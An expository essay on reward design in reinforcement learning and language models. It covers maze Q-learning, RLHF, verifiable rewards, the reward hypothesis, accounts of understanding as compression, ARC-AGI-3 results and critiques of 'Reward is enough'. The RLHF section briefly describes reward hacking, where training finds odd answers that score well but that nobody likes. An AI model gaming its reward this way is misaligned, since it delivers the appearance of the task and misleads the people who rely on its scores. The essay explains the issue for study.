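# Reward Design for General Intelligence: Can Rewards for Solving Problems Produce Understanding?

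## What is a reward, and what is being asked of it?

In artificial intelligence, a reward is a number that a system receives after it acts and that training increases over time. Reward design means choosing that number. Developers of game-playing programs, robots and language models mostly give rewards for success at a task they have set, such as winning a game, gripping an object or giving a correct answer. These are problem-solving rewards, meaning rewards for reaching a solution or goal that someone other than the system has set.

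Rewards for solving problems have produced programs that play Go and chess better than any human. To score highly, a system might develop general intelligence and understanding, or it might learn only the rewarded skill. Understanding here means a grasp of how the parts of a domain depend on one another, which lets a system handle new cases. Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect. Some would supplement or replace the problem-solving reward with other signals, including accurate prediction, curiosity, control over the environment and a steady supply of newly invented problems.

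### A maze with one reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward. It divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count even a robot's body as part of the environment, because the agent is only the part that decides. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

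An agent moves through a maze of five squares. The start square opens only onto a junction. From the junction, the agent can turn left into a dead end, turn right into a corridor, or go back. The corridor leads to the exit. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0.

Training aims to increase the cumulative reward, the total over a whole run. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per move, the direct route of three moves is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the start, and a five-move route that first visits the dead end is worth about 0.66. Without the discount, both routes would score exactly 1, and so would an escape that took a thousand moves, so the reward would provide no incentive to escape quickly, even if the designer wanted that.

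One simple training method keeps a table with an entry for every move from every square. Each entry, written Q(s, a) for move *a* from square *s*, estimates the discounted reward that will follow. All entries start at 0, so at first the agent wanders at random. After each move, training shifts the entry for that move halfway towards a target, which is the reward *r* just received plus 0.9 times the best entry in the new square *s′*:

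Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ½ [ r + 0.9 · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

On the first run nothing changes until the agent stumbles into the exit, when the entry for that last move rises from 0 to 0.5. If the second run happens to turn right at the junction, the entries develop like this:

| | Start to junction | Junction to corridor | Corridor to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
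| After run 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many runs | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The policy is to take the move with the highest entry, apart from an occasional random move in case something better exists. At the junction, the agent turned right one time in three at first, but after the second run it nearly always turns right. The effect of the reward has spread backwards from the exit, one square per run.

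The maze agent reaches the exit by the shortest route without a world model. A world model is information inside an agent that lets it predict what follows from each action in each state. With one, the agent could work out the route before walking it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, lists such a model as an optional part of a reinforcement learning system.

Training uses reward to change an agent, but the trained agent need not want reward. Textbooks often say that the reward defines the agent's goal. This is a harmless way to describe the problem the designer has posed, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of the agent. In the maze, the update rule uses the reward of 1 at the exit to change the table, and the reward has no further role. Once training stops, the agent still turns right, even if the designer removes the reward or moves the exit into the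 dead end on the left. The table's entries are estimates of reward, but the designer could replace them with a list of the best moves without changing the agent's behaviour. Whether large systems nevertheless come to seek reward is an empirical question, and the answer affects how far anyone can trust them.

### The signals that train a language model

A training signal is any quantity that training uses to change a system. Current language models get their abilities from several such signals, only some of which are rewards.

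Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training signal is the prediction error, which is larger the less probable the network had made the word that actually came next. The error is one bit if the network gave that word a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave it one eighth. Training adjusts the network to lower the average error, and the result is called a base model. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classes this as self-supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The network learns from text that other people wrote, which supplies the right answer every time, and it takes no actions whose consequences come back to it.

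Human preference usually comes next. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where *a* and *b* are the scores, so if A scores two points higher, people have about an 88 per cent chance of preferring it. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, because the scores are reliable only for answers like those that people compared. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd answers that score well but that nobody likes, which is an example of reward hacking, or gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend.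 Human feedback is attractive because, as Silver and colleagues note, it can convey goals that people recognise on sight but could not write down.

Automatic checks provide the third signal. When a math problem has a known answer, or a program has a suite of tests, a checker can award 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure without a human judge, which is called a verifiable reward. In one common scheme, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the six failures are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. The simplest checks look only at the result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and every step of a successful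 attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones.

The maze exit and the test suite both reward success at a set task. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own learning or situation. The maze agent might receive 1 for each square it enters for the first time, or a reward whenever its predictions of what lies round the corner improve. The update rule would stay the same, but the agent would behave differently, because an agent rewarded for new squares has as much reason to visit the dead end as the exit. Intrinsic rewards can also serve an outside purpose. Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution selected animals for reproductive success, while each animal learns during its lifetime from an internal reward that favours reproductive success but is not identical to it.

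### What counts as general intelligence

Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as "the ability to flexibly achieve a variety of goals in different contexts". They give the example of people, who solve problems of movement by swimming or skiing, and problems of communication by writing or sign language, depending on the circumstances. The definition covers what a system can achieve but not how it does so.

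Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already turned a similar idea into a measure. They needed one that would apply to any machine, including machines with no language, to which nobody could explain a task. So they used what animal trainers use, a reward that the subject must learn to obtain. The measure covers every environment that a computer program could describe, each with its own built-in reward and with total reward capped at 1. An agent's score is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect to collect in each environment. The weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count more.

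Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low intelligence under this measure because it is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below an elementary learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that learner gains a little reward in almost every environment. The ranking matches what people mean when they call a system narrow.

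Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given description, so any real test is an approximation. The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with their emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to simplicity. This disagreement matters in practice because changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

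### Three questions about any reward

Arguments about reward often treat three separate questions as one: whether a reward can express a given goal, whether maximising that reward would require general intelligence, and whether training would in practice find a system that maximises it.

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives counterexamples for the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a designer wants an agent on a grid to pick any direction and always move that way. A reward for stepping north cannot depend on whether the previous step was north, so no such reward makes the four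 policies that do this better than all the others. The paper also proves that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments separately, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to write one reward for an agent that must work everywhere.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and prove that a reward of the standard kind can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

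- Any two prospects are comparable.
- Preferences do not run in circles.
- A preference between two prospects survives when each is mixed in equal measure with the same third prospect.
- For any three prospects in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, adding the same experience to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between them by a fixed factor, but may not reverse which is better. The same-direction task violates this axiom because north is the better second step after a first step north, while east is better after a first step east. This is easy to fix by including the agent's last move in its observation, after which an ordinary reward is enough.

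Other failures are harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a hard limit, such as running the fastest taxi service that keeps average energy use under a cap, can violate the third and fourth axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that living things have goals of this form, which counts against dismissing such preferences as irrational and no loss. The difficulty comes from drives that act as minimum requirements, not from having many drives, since a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number.

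Even when rewards do express a goal, a single reward has no meaning on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) raises the question of what a reward of "7" means. By the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the preferences, so a 7 has meaning only relative to the other possible rewards. None of this is much of an obstacle for most set tasks, because a win at Go or a correct answer is easy to reward. Understanding is a harder goal to express, because the designer first needs a way to tell when it is present.

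A goal that can be expressed as a reward may still require very little of the agent. The five-square maze takes only three moves. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is optimal. By contrast, Silver and colleagues imagine a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected in the real world. To maximize this reward, an agent might have to learn the tides, invent machinery and persuade people to help. How much intelligence an agent needs therefore depends on both the reward and the environment. Silver and colleagues conjecture that in a rich enough environment, maximizing almost any reward would require all the abilities of general intelligence. They rightly separate this conjecture from the reward hypothesis, since a numerical reward could express every goal even if no single goal required broad abilities.

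Even when a reward expresses the goal perfectly, training may not find a system that maximizes it. Imagine a maze of twenty rooms in a row, each with two doors, where a wrong door ends the run and the agent is rewarded only for getting through the last room. The best policy is a list of the twenty correct doors. But an agent choosing at random will complete the maze about once in a million runs, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. Silver and colleagues accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments, but conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will succeed in practice.

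Rewards that express the same task can also differ greatly in how well an agent learns from them. Abel and colleagues distinguish the reward that defines a task from the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Their theorems concern the first role, but one of their experiments touches on the second. They trained agents, with a method like the one in the maze above, on a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where more than a third of moves slipped sideways. Some agents received the usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Others received a reward that an algorithm had built to make two very cautious policies optimal. The second group quickly learned one of those policies, while the first settled on slightly different behaviour, which was optimal under the usual reward. The algorithm started from a list of the acceptable policies, so it already had the solution, which designers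 seldom do.

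## What would show that a system understands, and does not merely perform?

A high score is weak evidence of understanding. A student can get full marks in an exam by memorising past papers, and the maze agent reaches the exit every time without a world model. Philosophers disagree about what is missing in such cases, and some think nothing is missing.

### Connections, mastery and compression

Many philosophers hold that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites versions of this view from Stephen Grimm, who writes of seeing how parts relate to each other, and Jonathan Kvanvig, who stresses conceptual and explanatory links between pieces of information. Michael Strevens goes further and argues that there is no understanding without explanation. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of an overheating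 car. A novice driver knows the rule that you should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the circulating fluid cools the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. The mechanic can therefore work out which repair would help.

Robert Brandom thinks that practical mastery is enough for understanding. On this view, a mathematics student should practise until they reliably make the right inferences, rather than wait for a feeling of insight. Philipp Koralus likewise argues that competence is the only part of the idea of understanding worth caring about, in people or in machines. This would suit reward designers, because a reward can measure competence directly.

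Queloz and Beckmann reply that understanding, unlike competence, depends on how a mind is organised and not just on behaviour. Achilles wins fights mostly through strength and reflexes, so reliable success need not rest on understanding. Two people with identical records may also differ in how they would handle an unfamiliar case. Brandom or Koralus could answer that real mastery includes unfamiliar cases, but nobody can watch a doctor treat every possible patient. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people developed the concept of understanding to get around this limit, because asking a doctor a few questions about why a treatment works gives better evidence of how they will treat future patients than a short record of past ones.

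A third tradition, strongest in computer science, identifies understanding with compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a shorter description. (The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has even proposed progress in compression as a reward.) The idea has a precise form. Let L be the length of a description in bits, D the data and M a model of the data. The model compresses the data if

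L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

The first term is the cost of writing down the model, and the second is the cost of whatever the model fails to predict.

A sequence of 1,000 letters, each A or B, takes 1,000 bits to store as it stands. If the letters alternate except in ten places, the rule "repeat AB" might take 50 bits and each exception about 10 bits to locate, for a total of about 150. A model that listed the whole sequence would leave no exceptions, but it would take 1,000 bits itself and so save nothing. It would also be useless for guessing the next letter, which the rule usually gets right. The number of bits needed to describe what a model fails to predict is the same quantity as the prediction error that a base model is trained to reduce, which is one reason some researchers expect text prediction to produce understanding.

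### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who makes Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand. Both have compressed the same data, but only Kepler has learned anything about the planets. The shorthand would work on other texts in the same notation, but it would not predict where Venus will be next month.

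Compression therefore always depends on some regularity, but that regularity may be in the notation rather than the subject. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, which makes prediction and compression possible. Understanding is deeper when the model is shorter, more accurate and applies to more things, as Newton's laws apply to moons and comets as well as planets. This account combines the philosophical tradition's focus on grasping connections with the computational tradition's focus on compression.

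A shorter model is not always better for a given purpose. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single symbol, ↑, meaning "not both". This shortens the list of basic symbols, but it turns "A or B" into (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B) and makes everyday reasoning almost unreadable. The formula handles this case well because it also includes the second term.

The theory has more trouble with understanding that nobody can state as principles, such as a wise judge's or a master craftsman's. Queloz and Beckmann answer that such people also have models, but tacit ones, and that their success in new cases is evidence of compression. This answer is plausible but nearly circular. If success in new cases is the only evidence for the model, the model cannot also explain that success, and the theory adds little to Brandom's. The theory needs an independent way to detect the model.

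### Opaque understanding

People want models that they can remember, show to others and teach. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these needs push human understanding towards a few simple principles. The model learned by a system trained only to predict accurately does not have to meet these needs, so it may be vast and impossible to follow. Queloz and Beckmann call this opaque understanding, and count many deep learning systems and large climate models as examples.

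Some systems reason in ways people can read, but they perform worse. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) presents a program without neural networks that searches for short programs to explain the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. People can read every step of its reasoning, and it costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle, but it solved only 13 per cent of the public puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent.

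Whether opaque understanding counts as understanding depends partly on the definition. Henk de Regt equates understanding a phenomenon with having an explanation of it, so he would presumably say it does not. Queloz and Beckmann's definition requires only a model of the domain's structure, whether or not anyone can read it. Their definition seems better, because people readily credit a chess grandmaster with understanding a position even when the grandmaster cannot say why a move is good. But an opaque system without such a model can predict just as accurately by relying on superficial regularities, as long as conditions stay the same. An examiner who cannot ask the system for its principles therefore needs evidence beyond accurate prediction.

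### Four tests

Queloz and Beckmann list several signs of understanding: concise explanation, accurate prediction, success on hard new cases, sensible answers to what-if questions, and errors that follow a pattern. Together with the older accounts, these signs suggest four tests, which are easy to picture in the maze.

| Test | What an examiner would do in the maze | How a system could pass without understanding |
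|---|---|---|
| Transfer to changed conditions | Move the exit and count the moves the agent needs to find it | The change resembles something it has practised |
| Answers about what would happen if | Ask where the agent would be if it turned left and then went back | It has seen the question and answer before |
| An accurate, recoverable world model | Extract the agent's prediction for every move and compare it with the real maze | The information is present, but the agent does not use it to act |
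| An explanation another can use | Give a newcomer the agent's account of the maze and see whether it helps | It repeats an explanation that someone else wrote |

The trained maze agent would fail all four. Its table would guide a newcomer to the exit, but only until the exit moved.

Brandom and Koralus would consider the transfer test sufficient if the changes were varied enough. The what-if and world-model tests check for a grasp of connections, which provides the independent evidence that was missing for tacit understanding. The explanation test is the hardest for opaque systems, which might pass the other three and still fail it. Failing it is therefore stronger evidence that a system would be a poor teacher than that it lacks understanding. Queloz and Beckmann caution that these signs are reliable because people find it hard to produce them all without understanding. It may be easier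 for a machine trained on millions of explanations.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Testing transfer is difficult when a system has been trained on much of the internet, because the examiner rarely knows what is new to it. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by the skills it already has. A program that needs a million games to play chess as well as a beginner does after fifty has the same skill as the beginner, but it learned far less from each game. ARC Prize accordingly treats intelligence as the rate at which an agent converts information from its environment into behaviour, and defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, counts only the reward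 an agent collects, so an agent with the answers built in scores at least as well as one that has to work them out.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test on this principle. The player sees a coloured grid and can press keys or click, but gets no instructions. The player therefore has to discover both how the game works and what counts as completing it, as *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) explains. The games assume only basic notions, such as what an object is, and people can solve all the games. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy. ARC Prize keeps a set of games hidden so that no model can memorise them.

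In May 2026 the leading models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In the 160 replays analysed, a common failure was that a model saw correctly what a single action did but formed a wrong idea of the game as a whole. Six months later the top scores were 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to ARC Prize. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

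By this test's measure, the best models learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, but the test counts only moves made in the game, not computation or earlier training. Keeping the games hidden prevents developers from training on the answers, but they can still train on thousands of similar games, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier puzzles in the series became vulnerable in this way. How GPT-6 Astra played is therefore more informative than its score. ARC Prize observed that it wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. From these, an examiner can recover at least part of a compact world model, which is closer to Kepler's achievement than to the stenographer's.

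The scores also depend heavily on memory. The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, determines what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists two kinds. With a standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, while a provider adapter preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came from an adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect in GPT-5.6.

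An agent can still do well by keeping good notes. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a compressed open model whose agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. They reached 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without training on the test games. But the gap between the two harnesses suggests that a model's notes often leave out information it needs to keep playing well, either because it has not written down what it understands or because it does not yet understand the game.

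### Handing over what an agent has learned

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tried to separate these two possibilities using 56 small text games, or worlds, with hidden rules. In one world the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent has not completed the operation three moves after starting it, the game ends. The agent wins after completing the operation four times. None of these rules appear on the screen, and the worlds use invented names so that agents cannot rely on what they learned in training.

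Each attempt, or life, earns from 0 to 5 marks for progress. Every world has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and successive lives use different versions. A sequence of moves that wins one version wins another at most 5 per cent of the time, so knowing the rules helps an agent in later lives more than remembering the moves.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Other agents played one life each. Some of them were told nothing, and the rest were given all the rules in a note written by the designer, also of at most 300 characters. The table gives average marks, counting only the last four lives for the chain and the single agent.

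| Model | Told nothing | Chain of notes | One agent with full memory | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

The last column lets Liu measure understanding separately from skill. Every model plays well once it knows the rules, so a low score in the other columns shows a lack of knowledge rather than poor play. Every model learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life.

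Each world's rules form a list of five to eight facts, 323 across all the worlds, so Liu could grade the notes as well as the play. A separate language model read only the note and answered a multiple-choice question about each fact, with one option for facts the note left out, so each fact was marked right, wrong or absent. Two such models agreed on 91 per cent of judgements. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30 per cent of the facts correctly after the first life and 50 per cent by the fifth, then stopped improving, although the designer had fitted all the facts into the same space. A correct fact stayed in the next note 89 per cent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time.

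To find out why, Liu changed what the writers could see. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the ordinary chain scored 1.65. When each writer could also read the full record of all earlier lives, the score rose to 3.47 and the notes contained about twice as many of the facts, though they were still limited to 300 characters. When the agents received the full record instead of a note, they scored 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24, so a newcomer could use another agent's experience about as well as its own. Instructions to revise the inherited note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

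Liu concludes that the missing rules were mostly ones the writers had not yet worked out. Some rules take several lives to see, and a writer who does not know which observations matter will discard the ones a later agent would have needed. The evidence fits this well, particularly since GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds it could solve within two lives. But the worlds are small and artificial, and the size of the loss may differ in real work. Liu's design follows an earlier experiment with human players, in which chains of people learned about as fast as individuals, but those people could pass on a route in addition to the rules.

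The remaining gap, between 3.47 and 4.29, is harder to interpret. These writers had all the evidence and enough space, yet their notes helped the next agent less than the raw record did. The writers may have missed some of the rules, or the agents may have been able to act on patterns in the record that they could not put into words, which would be opaque understanding on a small scale. Liu asked readers of the notes the questions about facts. Asking the agents that had played the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

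Learning and explaining also varied independently between models. GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from its own experience than GPT-6 Luna did, but its notes did not convey 48 per cent of that gain, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Scoring only how well each agent played would not have revealed this difference.

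## Could maximising one reward be enough for general intelligence?

Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind conjecture that a single simple reward could produce general intelligence if the agent lived in a rich enough world. Researchers have usually treated perception, language, planning and social skill as separate problems, each with its own measure of success. According to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, all these abilities exist because they help an agent obtain reward, so training an agent to obtain it well enough would produce them all together.

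The argument has three steps:

1. Rich environments demand many different abilities from anything that is to succeed in them.
2. An agent that is very good at maximising reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
3. Learning by trial and error can produce such an agent.

For the first step, Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals who might steal them. A reward for avoiding pain or for living longer would demand similar skills, so the choice of reward may matter little. The squirrel also has to learn, because no brain could hold at birth all the knowledge it might need. A person, for example, might need to know about polar bears or lions, depending on whether they were born in the Arctic or Africa.

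The second step is close to a truism. If every way of getting a high reward requires memory, any agent that gets a high reward has memory. The third step is the conjecture that matters to engineers, and the main evidence for it is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Its reward in Go was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward it learned openings, local fighting, how to balance influence and territory, and to play safe when ahead. Earlier researchers had tried to program each of these skills separately. The same method produced different skills in chess. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so AlphaZero is evidence that one reward can integrate many skills within one domain. Silver and colleagues accept that their examples are far narrower than the natural world.

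### Collecting pebbles

The boldest example in "Reward is Enough" is an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, because nobody would choose that reward to teach intelligence. An agent that only picks up the pebbles at its feet soon runs out, so it does better if it can recognise pebbles from a distance and find its way to beaches. Eventually it might quarry rock, shape its own pebbles and found a company to collect more.

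Each of these steps raises the total, but whether they are worth taking depends on how much the agent's objective discounts the future. Suppose that it can gather 1,000 pebbles a day by hand for ever, or spend 1,000 days building a quarry that then yields a million a day. The discounted totals are:

| | Discount of 0.99 per day | Discount of 0.999 per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gather by hand | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
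| Build the quarry first | about 4,300 | about 368,000,000 |

With the smaller discount factor, the agent should stay on the beach, but with the larger one the quarry is worth hundreds of times more. So whether collecting the same pebbles in the same world requires engineering can depend on the discount factor the designer chooses.

Even when building a quarry is the better plan, an agent learning by trial and error may never find it. Gathering by hand yields pebbles every day, while any first step towards a quarry means fewer pebbles. An agent acting at random is very unlikely to build a quarry, just as one choosing doors at random hardly ever gets through twenty rooms. Silver and colleagues make no guarantee about sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it performs well. They say this will depend on the environment, the learning method and the agent's built-in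 tendencies.

Silver and colleagues do suggest ways for an agent to learn more from the reward. It can use its own estimates of future reward as extra signals, as the maze agent did when the value of the exit spread backwards through its table. It can also learn to predict its observations and plan with those predictions, or watch how others collect pebbles. These additions are sensible, but they make the hypothesis weaker than its name suggests, because much of the learning would then come from prediction errors, while the reward would set the goal. Silver and colleagues argue that prediction alone could not be enough, because it gives an agent no basis for choosing an action.

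### Circularity and behaviourism

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis circular in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward is the measure of achieving them, then saying that intelligence comes from maximising reward does not explain intelligence. Roitblat compared this to the doctor in Molière who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

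The charge that the claim is true by definition is partly fair. Silver and colleagues write that if an environment requires social intelligence, maximising reward there will produce it, which would be true in any world. But it is not true by definition that maximising a reward for collecting pebbles would require the ability to achieve many unrelated goals. That claim is false in the environment that Legg and Hutter describe, where an agent earns the maximum reward by doing nothing. To test it elsewhere, someone would have to define a rich environment without mentioning the abilities it requires. Silver and colleagues offer only a comparison with the complexity of the natural world.

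Roitblat also sees a return to behaviourism, B. F. Skinner's programme of explaining behaviour by a history of rewards and punishments. So does Glukhov (2022) in *Reward is not enough*. Noam Chomsky attacked that programme in 1959, arguing that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" could just as well have said "crooked" or suggested lunch. Skinner could always suppose that some earlier reward explained the remark, but he had no evidence of one. Silver and colleagues reply that their agents, unlike Skinner's, can build and use internal states. Glukhov answers that Skinner never denied internal states, but thought them secondary. Glukhov seems right about Skinner, but this does little to weaken the reply, since engineers can give an agent a memory and a world model whatever Skinner thought of them.

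Chomsky's complaint about explanations after the fact is more serious, because a suitable reward is always easy to find. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct one for any policy that picks one definite action in each state. If you give the agent +1 for taking that action and −1 otherwise, the policy is optimal, however stupid it is. Silver and colleagues know this and make a riskier claim, that intelligence would arise from rewards that nobody had picked to produce it. The pebble reward is a proper example of that, but their squirrel is a weaker one because they are explaining abilities that squirrels already have.

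### How much the environment and the designer contribute

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and a method of searching through possible moves, and had it play against itself. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that stones may not be piled up. Roitblat concludes in TechTalks that most of the intelligence came from the designers. On this view, reward can select among the available actions but cannot create new ones. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. A general intelligence would have to work out its own way of representing a problem, which designers still do for their programs.

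The point about AlphaZero is correct, but selection can achieve more than Roitblat allows when actions combine. An agent that can type any of 95 characters has more than 10^197 possible texts of 100 characters, and some of them are working programs that nobody has written. The alternatives already exist, in a sense, and the difficulty is finding the good ones. Finding them takes a source of promising guesses, which may well come from people. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe an example in AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with reward based on a proof checker.

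Glukhov separates optimisations from inventions and thinks that reward can produce only optimisations. Glukhov's example is sending a message over a noisy line. One remedy is to repeat the message several times, and an agent maximising a reward could tune the number of repetitions. A better remedy is a block code, which adds to each block of data a short summary that the receiver can use to repair errors. Glukhov cannot imagine an agent inventing this by maximising a reward. But a computer can easily measure how many errors a code corrects and how much data it adds, which makes codes a promising subject for trial and error. AlphaZero's new strategies in chess and Go, which changed how people play, also show that a fixed reward can lead to ideas its designers did not have.

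The evolutionary evidence is harder for Silver and colleagues to answer. The Earth is as rich an environment as any, and they treat reproductive success as a reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. Yet Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms by biomass, with bacteria a distant second, and neither has a brain. Plants may be poor maximisers, and an organism that really maximised its reproduction may need intelligence. This would defend the first two steps of the argument but weaken the third, because selection has produced intelligence of the human kind only once in billions of years in the richest environment known.

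### Several aims in one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that an agent might learn by maximising rewards but deny that one number is an adequate reward. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a useful machine would have to balance the interests of different people. Silver and colleagues had said that a single number can represent a weighted combination of aims. Weighted sums have a known defect, which shows up in a delivery robot with three ways of working:

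| | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 10 | 0 |
| Creeping | 0 | 10 |
| Steady | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight *w* and care has weight 1 − *w*, rushing scores 10*w*, creeping scores 10(1 − *w*) and steady work scores 4. Either rushing or creeping always scores at least 5, so no weighting favours steady work, even if every customer prefers it.

The designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores at the end of the day, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This is still a single reward, so the defect is in weighted sums, not in single rewards generally. But the designer has to score the day as a whole, because a robot that alternated between speed and care would score 0 at every moment even if it did well on both overall. Strict priorities are a worse problem, because no single number can in general represent the ranking of someone who would never give up any care for any gain in speed. Vamplew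 and colleagues think some human aims are of this kind.

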